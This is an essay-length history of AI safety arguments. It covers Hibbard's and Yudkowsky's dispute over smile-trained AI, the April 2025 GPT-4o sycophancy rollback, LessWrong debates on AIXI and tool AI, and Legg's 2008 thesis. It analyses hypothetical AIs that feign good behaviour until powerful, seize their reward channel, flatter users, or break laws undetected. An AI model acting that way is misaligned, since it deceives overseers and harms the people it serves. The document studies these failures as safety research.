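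Only the last row is purely about caring, and it is the most damaging to Hibbard's plan. Yudkowsky imagined that Hibbard had taught an AI exactly which expressions count as human smiles. The AI would behave well while it could only get smiles by pleasing its programmers, but once it had the power, it would wire their faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. One commenter thought the argument was sound but weakened by the implausible example of molecular smileys, and suggested a drug in the water supply instead. Yudkowsky had used a drug as his example in 2003, and his later preference for smileys helped keep the argument on recognition, where Hibbard was stronger.

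Another commenter pointed out that the programmers' smiles would be worth almost nothing to such an AI compared with what it could produce later. Like the selfish AI, the AI would behave well mainly to win their trust, and it might claim to have understood the moral purpose behind their training.

A machine that understands people so well could presumably work out what its makers had wanted, and several readers asked why it wouldn't adopt that as its goal. The usual answer is that an early AI may be able to program more intelligent successors before it understands human values well, and it will pass on whatever goals it has then. By the time a successor understands what its makers meant, it has no reason to change its goals and may be too powerful for anyone else to change them. One critic proposed building an AI that wants to be moral and has to find out what morality is. This resembles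 Dewey's value learner and raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to specify what counts as finding out.

### Hibbard's later designs

In 2012 Hibbard changed his approach. That May he published the paper *Model-based Utility Functions*, which he describes as a solution to wireheading in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his work. In September he posted a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. VisFiles was his column in *Computer Graphics*.

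The agent in the May paper learns a model of its environment and values states of that model instead of values of its input. If *h* is the history of its actions and observations, *z* a possible state of the modelled world, and *u*(*z*) the value of that state, then in outline the history is worth

$$U(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h)\,u(z)$$

Suppose the agent could hold a photograph of a laughing crowd in front of its own camera. The history includes that action, so the agent's model predicts that the camera will show happiness while the real people blocked from view remain as they were. If the model assigns a 20% probability to those people being happy, and happiness is worth 1, the trick is worth 0.2. Helping them might raise the figure to 0.8, so the agent helps them. The same reasoning stops the agent from substituting mannequins for people, as long as the model distinguishes the two and *u* gives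 mannequins no value.

This is close to what Dai had asked for in 2002, and it runs into the difficulty he foresaw. Somebody has to find the part of the agent's learned model that represents happy people, which raises the classification problem again.

The formula does not rule out the drug, because drugged people may really be happy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first released in November 2014, Hibbard (2015) calls this problem "corrupting the reward generator", since people's judgements generate the reward and the agent can change the people. He proposed to evaluate outcomes at one time from the viewpoint of people at another. Suppose that people today would give a drugged future 0.1 and a future of ordinary contentment 0.8, while drugged people would give their own condition 1. An agent that uses the ratings of each future's inhabitants will choose the drug, while one that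 uses the ratings of people today will choose ordinary contentment.

In 2003 Hibbard had left this task to the machine's intelligence, but here a formula performs it. He had always wanted a machine's values to develop along with humanity's, yet the judgements of people in 2015 would bind everyone who came later. If the agent instead updates its reference point regularly, it may be able to alter people in small steps, each acceptable to those living just before it. The book discusses how such systems could adapt as humanity evolves, and it presents its proposals as a snapshot of research in progress.

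Hibbard had also come to agree with Yudkowsky about how literally a machine may pursue its goal. In the book, he imagines a company called Omniscience whose AI converses with everyone and understands society better than any human. The chief executive can't follow its reasoning and tells it to maximise profits. The AI knows the laws and social norms but breaks them whenever it can avoid the legal consequences. Hibbard credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about this kind of danger.

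In December 2012 *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won the institute's Turing Prize for the best AGI safety paper at the AGI-12 and AGI Impacts conferences, and Hibbard became one of the institute's research associates the same month. In 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

### Models trained on human approval

Developers have since tried something much like Hibbard's 2001 plan. To train a chatbot on human feedback, they typically collect people's ratings of its answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use the predictions as the reward. This method follows Hibbard's two stages but rewards approval of an answer instead of a happy face.

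In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

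This case supports Yudkowsky's point about caring. Real people gave the ratings, so the failure did not depend on the model misclassifying something else as a human. Training produced more of what people approved of and less of what was good for them, which makes the case more like the drug example than the mannequin example. As in the tank example, good results in testing did not carry over to general use.

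Chatbots support Hibbard's position on recognition. They can easily tell a smiling person from a smiley, and they can explain why flattery may harm someone. They also acquire most of their knowledge in a different order from that assumed in the argument about timing. A language model learns human concepts from an enormous amount of text before anyone rewards it for approval, so its trainers start with a system that already has some grasp of what people mean by happiness. Hibbard had hoped that such an understanding would direct the machine's behaviour, but in GPT-4o it didn't prevent flattery once the reward favoured it.

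The episode is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's most serious prediction, that the machine would seem to work until nobody could stop it, because users noticed the flattery almost at once and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Hibbard could also object that a thumbs-up measures immediate satisfaction, whereas he had asked for long-term happiness. But nobody can record a person's long-term happiness while the model is in training. A developer who wants to reward long-term happiness has to use a prediction of it, and the model may then learn to raise the predicted happiness instead of the person's actual happiness.

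## AIXI on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky had more room to explain AIXI on Overcoming Bias than in his 2006 chapter. From 2007 he wrote there almost every day, and many readers learned about Solomonoff induction and AIXI from his posts and the arguments in the comments. At first the theory served mainly as a standard of good reasoning and as support for a definition of intelligence. Later, on LessWrong, people argued more about AIXI's faults and whether an agent with those faults should be treated as an ideal.

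### A standard of good reasoning

In a September 2007 post on Occam's razor, Yudkowsky considered why "a witch did it" is not the simplest explanation of everything. The sentence is short only because listeners already know what a witch is. Solomonoff's measure of simplicity is instead the length of a program that would produce the evidence. The equations of electromagnetism fit into a short program, but a program that explained lightning by Thor would have to simulate an angry mind. Electromagnetism is therefore the simpler explanation, although it takes much longer to teach.

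In 2014 Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, argued that Solomonoff's predictor is worth using as a standard even though no computer can run it. For every computable predictor, someone can write a program that runs the predictor, reads its forecast of the next bit and outputs the opposite. The predictor is then wrong every time, while another program could predict the same sequence perfectly. No program can do this to Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can run it. Solomonoff's predictor also never does worse than any computable rule by more than a fixed amount, so it can serve as a common standard.

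Yudkowsky also used ideal reasoning to guess what a superintelligence could do. In May 2008 he pointed out that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. He thought human scientists fell far short of this limit, and wrote that a superintelligence close to it would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a webcam film of a falling apple. The limit is correct, but it concerns only data. AIXI considers every program, so it considers general relativity from the start, whereas a physical machine has to search for the theory, and the number of bits from the webcam does not measure how much computing that would take.

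### Intelligence as the power to achieve goals

In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure what he called optimisation power. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and count those at least as good as the outcome it achieved. The smaller their share of the total, the more power the agent has shown:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}$$

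Opening a combination lock takes 10 bits of optimisation power if only one of its 1,024 settings works. A thief scores 10 whether he works out the combination or tries every setting. To distinguish these methods, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation and proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He also required intelligence to work across many domains, as it does in people, who can learn to build both hives like bees and dams like beavers.

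Like Yudkowsky's definition, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure rates an agent by its results, regardless of its inner workings, and requires it to do well across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's formula specifies exactly which environments count and how much, while Yudkowsky left this open. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, which ignores computing time, but its efficiency would be zero under Yudkowsky's definition because it uses infinite resources for a finite result.

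The idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals is older than AIXI, Hutter's theory. Goertzel, for example, had been using a similar definition since the 1990s. Hutter's theory made it possible to write the idea as a formula, which gave the people around the Singularity Institute something more definite to cite.

The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a web page that a blogger copied that April, lists eight research areas, with "Mathematical Theory of General Intelligence" first. It credits Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg with important work and calls Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence excellent. The institute wanted to develop practical intelligence tests from this definition and to extend decision theory to systems that rewrite their own code.

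The order of the list is weak evidence of the institute's priorities, because the same page calls AGI design, the seventh area, arguably the most critical. Much of the rest concerns software, such as a simulated world for testing AI systems and a parser for Lojban, an artificial language based on logic. The latest dated work on the page is from 2006, so the text is probably several years older than the copy. The institute's co-founder had used AIXI in 2003 as an example of a deadly design, but the institute still regarded the theory behind it as a foundation for its own research.

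### Could AIXI be a tool?

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered Holden Karnofsky, who doubted that anyone needed to build an agent at all. Yudkowsky argued that AI safety required specialists who could look at Hutter's equation, ignore the accompanying English, and see that the agent will try to control its reward channel and "may drop an anvil on its own head". Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces Karnofsky's alternative, tool AI, to a discussion in July 2011.

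Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which calculates a route, displays it and leaves the driving to the user. He sketched a more general version in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest utility and its predicted effects. AIXI does much the same calculation but then carries out the action.

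In the comments, Karnofsky described his tool in terms of AIXI's equation. He didn't consider AIXI a promising route to AI, but he hoped its exactness would show where the tool idea might fail. People would ask the tool for the best plan, then question it about the plan's effects on things they cared about.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's equation cannot express such a request. The programs AIXI considers could represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or as something no human would recognise, but AIXI uses only their predictions of its input. A designer can replace the reward with any other function of that input, but cannot give AIXI a goal defined by a feature of the outside world.

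Yudkowsky's example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. He asked for an agent that, given unlimited computing power, would behave in this universe as if it wanted gliders. The designer was not allowed to tell the agent in advance that its world is a grid of cells. AIXI considers infinitely many programs as possible models of its world. One might store the grid cell by cell, and another might store a list of moving shapes. Both could predict the same camera images, but counting the gliders would take a different procedure for each. Counting gliders in the images would be easy, but a picture of a glider held in front of the camera would count too.

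One reader divided the problem into three cases. Designers who know the rules of their universe can define a glider by those rules. If they know only that the universe is some kind of cell grid, they can ask for the smallest moving pattern, whatever the rules turn out to be. The hardest case is when they know gliders only by their appearance, because the AI can change the appearance. Dai had foreseen this difficulty in 2002, and it also affects Hibbard's model-based utility functions.

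Karnofsky replied that software developers deal with such problems all the time. Google Maps has limited inputs, and he could not make sense of a printout of its calculations, but its route map shows him what he needs to know. Yudkowsky thought the comparison understated the difficulty. He cited the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry that won its 2007 progress prize blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily explain why such a system had made a particular recommendation.

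Another reader defended AIXI as a tool. Its hypotheses are programs, so people could inspect them or sample the futures they predict. If AIXI received Wikipedia as input, it could predict later versions of Wikipedia, which would describe the effects of a plan. This is a good answer to the claim that predictions of sense data must be useless. But a future encyclopedia would record what people believed, so a plan that deceived everyone would look harmless in it.

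*Reply to Holden* also makes objections that do not depend on AIXI. A tool might say that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, but nobody could check how the protein folds. Requiring the tool's predictions to be accurate would not be enough either. In a reader's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that he will almost certainly die soon. Hearing this, he kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

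Yudkowsky's point about AIXI is correct for the agent Hutter defined, but it isn't an argument against every tool. He said he meant it only to explain why AIXI could not represent Karnofsky's suggestion. The patient's case is a more general objection, because it applies to any system that chooses its answers by their effects on the reader. A system that reports its calculations without selecting them for their effects on the reader would avoid this objection, but people might not understand the report.

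### The anvil problem

In 2014, Bensinger took up the problem Yudkowsky had raised in his remark about the anvil. He called the underlying fault Solomonoff Cartesianism, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Bensinger made his argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of the theory.

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, so none of them can contain an exact copy of AIXI, which is uncomputable. Its formula also assumes that its future selves will, in Yudkowsky's words, "similarly update and maximize". AIXI could therefore learn every detail of the computer it runs on and still plan as though it would keep reasoning after that computer was crushed. Bensinger suggests that it might smash a dirty camera in the hope of a clearer view.

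Xia proposes adding programs that can stop, so that AIXI can represent death. Bensinger replies that such programs would have too little weight. Suppose one program fits everything AIXI has seen and keeps producing output after the anvil falls. A second program fits the same past but stops when the anvil falls, and needs 20 more bits to specify that moment. AIXI will give the second program about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the anvil falls, so no earlier experience can change that ratio.

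Xia's other main remedy is training. People could lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it approaches a cliff, just as parents scold a child. Bensinger sees several problems with this:

- AIXI learns to predict what its teachers consider dangerous, so it will ignore a danger they have missed.
- It may notice that the punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there.
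- Small punishments do not teach it that a fall would end all reward, and it may suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom.

Xia suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell so that it fears returning there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger objects that this false belief would affect the agent's other beliefs in ways nobody could predict.

He distinguished AIXI's mistake from that of a toddler who has never seen anything crushed. The toddler lacks data and can learn, but AIXI, he argued, starts with a mistaken prior that more data will not necessarily correct. This was his most important claim, and he admitted in the comments that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death.

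### What AIXI researchers replied

Three specialists on AIXI commented on drafts, and Bensinger posted their replies without their names. One of them praised *The Problem with AIXI* as "mindful and well-intended", but thought the problem would matter only once AIXI was far more intelligent than people. He expected an AIXI with a body to observe that body and build a good enough model of it, though never a perfect one, and he pointed out that people don't understand themselves perfectly either.

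Another specialist saw no real difference between the end of all observations and an endless black screen with the lowest reward, which AIXI can represent without any change to the theory. He also thought AIXI could handle many kinds of damage. For example, if tampering made a robot raise its left arm whenever AIXI chose the right, AIXI would treat this as a change in the environment and adapt, as long as a computer program could describe the change.

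The specialist who praised the dialogue added that Hutter's theory already includes programs that stop or run forever without further output. AIXI could treat the lack of output as death, and he thought the right experience might bring the probability of death close to 1. He wanted someone to prove or disprove this. The third specialist worried instead that, because agents like AIXI eventually stop exploring, an environment could behave predictably until they stop and then change its rules.

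Hutter's formula partly supports the replies. A program that stops before the end of AIXI's planned lifetime adds nothing to the expected reward, so AIXI has a reason to avoid any death it believes in. What matters is how likely it thinks death is at the moment of choice. Suppose it has 10,000 cycles left and earns 0.5 in each. It believes that dropping the anvil will end all reward with probability *p*, raise the reward to 1 for good with probability *q*, and otherwise change nothing. Dropping the anvil is then worth

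$$5{,}000 + 5{,}000\,(q-p)$$

Leaving the anvil alone is worth 5,000, so AIXI drops it if *q* is greater than *p*. Before AIXI has any relevant experience, both outcomes are strange hypotheses with little weight, and nobody can say in general which has the shorter program. This supports Bensinger's worry about an untrained AIXI.

AIXI could get relevant experience, though. One reader imagined a single AIXI controlling several machines that are in different places and share their data. Whenever something destroys a machine, AIXI receives nothing more from that place and can't act there. A short program could then make every input and output depend on a working machine, while a program that exempted the last machine would need extra bits. Bensinger's claim about the stopping program fails here, because the connection between damage and silence already helps to explain the past. AIXI could probably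 learn to protect itself if its makers gave it such experience, but its definition does not guarantee that they will.

Bensinger's point about self-improvement is harder to answer. AIXI has no reason to upgrade its reasoning, which is perfect by definition. A real machine that approximates AIXI could benefit from better hardware, but it might never understand why if it copied AIXI's assumptions about itself.

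Dai thought Bensinger was describing a problem that already had a solution. In Dai's decision theory, an agent considers what would happen in every world it cares about if its algorithm gave a certain output. A crushed computer no longer runs the algorithm, so the agent can infer that it would lose influence there. Yudkowsky accepted that this might solve part of the problem, but said it did not explain how the agent would recognise the computers that run its algorithm, or what it should do when somebody adds a new sensor.

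### Attempts at a formal answer

Cole Wyeth, who later worked on the anvil problem with Hutter, argued with him about it for some time before they found they were using different definitions. Hutter's formula determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not what it does after somebody interferes and makes it act differently.

Suppose engineers attach electrodes to the computer, so that it sometimes outputs "left" when the formula gives "right". One version of AIXI reads "left" in its record and treats it as its own past choice. Wyeth compares this version to a player who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend. The player can't tell from the friend's moves whether the controller works, and this AIXI likewise learns nothing about the electrodes.

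A second version ignores the record and recomputes what it would have chosen. If it gets "right" but its camera shows that the arm moved left, it concludes that something in the world can alter its actions. If the electrodes follow the laws of physics, a simple program can connect these alterations with the state of the computer. That program will also predict that the agent loses all control if an anvil crushes the computer. Wyeth proved that this version does as well under computable tampering as an ordinary AIXI whose environment alters its moves. Engineers could therefore use mild tampering to teach it to avoid anvils, although it might still not recognize the value of more computing power.

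Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a more direct way of making AIXI part of the world it predicts. Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards but treats its actions as free choices made from outside the world. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole record, including the actions, as though one program had produced all of it. An action then becomes evidence about the world, so in the copy game, for example, the agent could take its own cooperation as a sign that the copy will cooperate. People had usually assumed this approach would fail, but nobody had proved it.

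The test case is a very simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. After a few cycles, a person would predict every reward correctly. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some sequences of actions, the confidence of joint AIXI's predictor in this rule repeatedly drops below some level short of certainty, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this because it gives a fixed weight to the program that copies actions to rewards, and the probability it assigns to the rewards can never fall below that weight.

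The difficulty arises because Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability for no next symbol at all. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.3 to a reward of 1, 0.1 to a reward of 0 and 0.6 to no next symbol. Rescaling the first two to add up to 1 makes them 0.75 and 0.25. With this correction, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing output, whatever the agent does. Whether it also works for environments with an element of chance is an open problem.

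These results are much narrower than the claim that AIXI would destroy itself. The failure concerns joint AIXI and requires an adversary to choose the actions. No computer program can generate the harmful sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose it. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorem confirms that careless embedding can ruin even a very simple prediction, but it does not show that the AIXI Bensinger discussed would drop the anvil.

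Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of "reflective AIXI", which MIRI researchers developed in 2015. Its environments can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This makes the agent and its environments equally hard to compute, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, so reflective AIXI has a better computability result than any shown for AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing time, and it is unclear how the theory would apply to a machine that improves itself.

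In the most extreme model that Ring and Orseau proposed in 2012, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to cover every problem of embedding, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### AIXI depends on the choice of machine

There is a different AIXI for every universal Turing machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The debate about the anvil took for granted that there was only one. Hutter had thought the choice of machine made little difference, and for prediction he was right. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which he wrote with Jan Leike, explains, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. If it takes a 100-bit program to translate from one machine to the other, Solomonoff's bound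 on the total error rises by at most about 35.

An agent that acts doesn't have this protection, since one wrong belief can keep it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter constructed universal machines that exploit this. To make AIXI sit still forever, one can choose a machine on which a very short program describes a trap. While the agent sits still, the trap behaves exactly as AIXI's other hypotheses predict. If the agent ever moves, its reward is zero from then on.

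Suppose the trap has a weight of 0.9 and sitting still earns 0.5 per cycle. Rewards never exceed 1, so the expected reward per cycle is at most 0.1 for moving and at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for sitting still. AIXI therefore sits still. Only moving would test the trap, so AIXI never gets evidence against it, even if moving would in fact earn 1 in every cycle.

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI based on one machine can score almost as low as any agent on a universal intelligence measure based on another. Leike and Hutter also proved that every agent, including one that acts at random, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's original theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal was correct, but for that class it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

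One objection is that nobody would choose such a machine except to make AIXI fail. Ordinary programming languages have no short command for this kind of trap, so an AIXI based on one of them would probably explore more sensibly. But there is no generally accepted definition of a natural machine, so people who argued about "what AIXI would do" were relying on their own sense of which programs are simple. The argument that AIXI would seize its reward channel relies on the same intuition, because an AIXI that expects a trap whenever it acts would not try to.

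### Real minds have limited computation

Goertzel's main complaint, a more practical one, was that a theory that ignores limits on time and memory leaves out most of what a designer needs to know, because much of a mind's structure exists to cope with those limits. The Singularity Institute made a milder version of this point on its research page, noting that nobody had yet connected the mathematical theory with practical designs. A reader of Yudkowsky's posts, who had tried several times to read an introduction to AIXI, complained that it addressed none of the hard parts of building an AI.

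MIRI's supporters answered that unlimited computing power makes a problem easier, so if nobody can specify an agent that wants gliders even with unlimited computing power, nobody can do it for a real computer either. This is a good reason to study idealised agents, and it explains why Yudkowsky stated the glider problem as he did, but it doesn't show that a real agent will share all of AIXI's faults.

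Karnofsky's sketch examined every possible action, but Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that Google Maps does not examine every route. A practical planner uses shortcuts and settles for a good answer, and the answer it finds depends on the shortcuts as well as the goal. He argued that a general AI's plans would likewise depend partly on what its algorithms could easily invent.

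The same is true of a plan to seize the reward channel. If the plan takes 30 steps, with two options at each step, it is one of about a billion possible sequences. AIXI evaluates them all, so it is certain to consider the plan. A limited agent considers it only if its search method leads to it, and a method that developed through ordinary work may not. The agent could also have faults that AIXI lacks, such as habits that once brought reward and no longer do.

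This objection weakens as agents improve, because a better planner misses fewer profitable plans. An argument from AIXI is therefore more convincing about a system far above human ability than about the first systems anyone might build. To apply it to a particular machine, one has to show that the machine maximises reward and that its search would find the plan.

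## The warning in Legg's 2008 thesis

Arguments about what AIXI would do matter in practice only if people might one day build something close to it. Legg discussed that possibility in the last chapter of *Machine Super Intelligence*, the thesis he defended in Lugano on 17 June 2008. Hutter supervised the thesis, and much of it reworks papers he and Legg had written together, but Legg notes in the preface that the closing discussion was new and his own.

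The chapter is 14 pages long and proves no theorems. The university's notice of Legg's defence describes it as a "more speculative" ending. Legg writes that superintelligence is almost taboo among researchers, who assure the public that the best computer in the world is perhaps as smart as an ant. He blames this on earlier disappointments. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and when progress was slower, funding agencies cut their support. The mood had improved by 2008, but most researchers still doubted that they would live to see truly intelligent machines. Legg wanted to show only that nobody could rule such machines out, and he did not try to predict when they would arrive.

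### Why a machine could surpass the brain

Legg first rejects the popular belief that a machine can never surpass its programmers because it can do only what they tell it to do. Programs already played chess and backgammon better than the people who wrote them, and one played a provably perfect game of checkers. He compares the idea that brains contain a special non-physical ingredient to vitalism, the old belief that living things depend on a force unknown to physics. He concedes that nobody can refute the idea about brains until someone builds an intelligent machine without the ingredient.

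If the brain is a physical machine, there is no reason to think it is the best one possible. It weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, which suits an animal that has to carry and feed it. A large supercomputer in 2008 used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much power. The brain's parts are also slow. Legg compares axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, with the wires on a microchip:

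| | Axon | Chip wire in 2008 | Advantage of the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | About 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | About 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | Up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Signal frequency | A few hundred per second at most | 4 billion per second | About 20 million times higher |

The figure of 300 million metres per second for signal speed is too high, because it is the speed of light in a vacuum and signals in real chips are slower. Even at a hundredth of that speed, chip signals would travel 40,000 times as fast as signals in an axon. Legg concludes only that axons leave room for improvement by "at least a few orders of magnitude".

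A pocket calculator has fast wires but is not intelligent. The speed of a machine's wires would matter if somebody first worked out how to reproduce what the brain does. A working copy that ran a thousand times as fast would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Legg adds that a machine could use specialised algorithms for different problems, and that one machine could copy what another had learned. But he cautions that such a machine may be physically possible and still be too difficult for people to design.

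### Three routes to an intelligent machine

The route closest to Legg's own research was to scale AIXI down. He listed several attempts, including an algorithm for repeated games, a learning rule he had developed from Hutter's unpublished notes, and AIXItl. None came close to the power of the theory. Legg's theorems partly explain why, since they imply that a very powerful general predictor has to be complicated. He thought researchers should aim to predict only those sequences that a computer can generate with limited resources, but nobody knew how best to define that class. He thought a breakthrough was possible but saw no way to estimate its probability. By October 2009, the programme for a talk Legg gave in London included MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that could learn simple games such as Pac-Man.

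Legg offers more evidence on brain simulation. He argues that engineers would not need to understand how thought arises if they could copy the brain's basic units and connect them correctly. They could also leave out the parts that control breathing, hunger and much of movement, and concentrate on the neocortex and two smaller structures connected to it. The neocortex handles vision, language and planning, yet it has much the same six layers almost everywhere, which suggests that a single learning method does all these jobs. Legg cites an experiment in which researchers rewired a newborn ferret's brain to send signals from the eyes to the region that normally processes sound, and that region learned to process them.

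He estimates the computing power this would take from the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in the human cortex:

$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses}\times 100\ \text{signals per second}=10^{16}\ \text{operations per second}$$

The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Legg expected machines ten times as fast within a few years. If the estimate was a hundred times too low, he wrote, people would have to wait ten years for a powerful enough computer. The first supercomputer officially measured above 10¹⁸ operations per second appeared in 2022, about fourteen years after the thesis.

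The calculation counts each signal at a synapse as one operation and assumes that every nerve cell fires a hundred times a second. Legg calls it crude. He reports that researchers who study the molecules in nerve cells tend to think the brain needs much more computing power, while some theorists think it could need less. Engineers also had a long way to go. An IBM group had recently simulated 8 million nerve cells with 50 billion synapses, roughly the scale of a mouse's neocortex, at a seventh of real speed.

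The last route is artificial evolution. Natural evolution took about 4 billion years to produce the human brain, and about 3 billion of them passed before multicellular life appeared. Engineers could skip that stage by giving their agents a ready-made virtual body. They could also select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favors spreading genes. Legg suggests using a practical version of his and Hutter's universal intelligence measure to test fitness. Agents would first solve trivial problems, then gradually harder ones, without losing the ability to solve the easy ones.

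Legg named two serious obstacles. Strong selection can leave a population of near-identical relatives, with too little variety for further progress. Even an efficient search might also need more computing power than anyone had. He wondered whether volunteers might lend their computers, as they had for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which had received over 2 million years of computer time.

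Progress since then has come mainly from artificial neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Legg lists neural networks among the techniques that might suddenly advance, but does not single them out. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he claims only that it is not obvious that every approach will fail.

### Why prepare for an unlikely event

Legg expects that soon after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, somebody will build a much larger one. He quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an improved successor and start an "intelligence explosion". Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence rather than their strength or speed, so Legg finds it difficult to imagine what would follow if machines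 were far more intelligent than humans. He thinks the result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

Legg argues that if the effects would be this large, even a small probability of such machines in the foreseeable future makes it prudent to prepare. Waiting for strong evidence that they are coming would leave too little time. Technology advances in leaps, while ethics develops slowly, often only after a technology has done harm. His example is gender and racial equality, which people debated for centuries and many parts of the world still reject.

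The point about timing is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose people need thirty years to settle the ethical questions, and convincing evidence appears only ten years before the machines do. The discussion then has to begin twenty years before that evidence appears, when most experts will consider it premature. Legg gives no such figures, nor any probability that the machines will arrive.

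His example of equality fits less well. Progress toward equality was slow partly because people who benefited from inequality resisted it, and discussing the issue earlier would not have removed their reason to resist. Hibbard had expected a similar conflict over AI, with corporations and governments on one side and the public on the other. More time to think helps people who are unsure what they want from machines, but it is less useful against owners who already know what they want.

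The argument also assumes that early work can achieve something, though Legg was not very hopeful about his own part in it. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated exchange from after the thesis, Despres asked Legg about his goals for the next decade. Legg replied that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety, but that the problem was very tricky and he was "not expecting much".

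### Legg's account of the Singularity Institute

Legg writes that a small but growing number of people were thinking about these issues, and calls the Singularity Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" devoted to the safe and beneficial development of powerful AI. As evidence that others were beginning to take the subject seriously, he lists eight speakers from the institute's 2007 conference, including Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT; Peter Norvig, the director of research at Google; and Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who later invested in DeepMind.

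Two of the speakers, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had started the conference series with Yudkowsky in 2006, so their presence is weak evidence of interest outside the institute's circle. Brooks and Norvig are better examples, although speaking at a conference does not imply agreeing with its organisers. Legg also names people who had written or spoken about the dangers elsewhere, including Bill Joy, Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society.

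Legg is more reserved about Yudkowsky, whom he introduces as the institute's main researcher. He describes Yudkowsky's documents on safety, ethics and Friendly AI without endorsing them, and remarks that none had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. This was a pointed remark in an academic thesis, because it meant that the leading organisation in the field had not yet submitted its main ideas to peer review, or had not got them through it.

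Legg also calls AIXI the only comprehensive mathematical theory of machine superintelligence at the time, and writes that for this reason the institute followed the work with interest and listed one of Hutter's texts among its core readings. This is accurate, but the thesis does not mention that the institute's co-founder considered AIXI a deadly design, as he had argued in the 2003 discussion that Legg took part in.

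### Danger from power, not from reward

The chapter ends with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thinks this may be too pessimistic about human nature. He writes that power is neither good nor evil in itself but "amplifies intention", and that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He thinks that with careful preparation, people might avoid disaster and bring about an age of great prosperity.

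Legg doesn't specify whose intention he means. If it is the owner's, the danger is that bad people will control the machine, and the remedy is to decide who may use it and for what. If it is the machine's, even a well-meaning owner may be in danger. Dai and Yudkowsky had argued for the second possibility by considering what an agent does when reward is its only goal, an argument Legg doesn't make in the chapter.

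Legg had supplied the premises for the warning earlier in the thesis. When he defines the reward, he writes that a good agent chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward from its environment. Taking control of the reward channel is one way to do this. To illustrate how general the framework is, he mentions a controller that keeps a nuclear reactor within safe limits, but he draws no warning from the example. If the controller's reward depended on a thermometer, it could cool the thermometer and let the reactor overheat.

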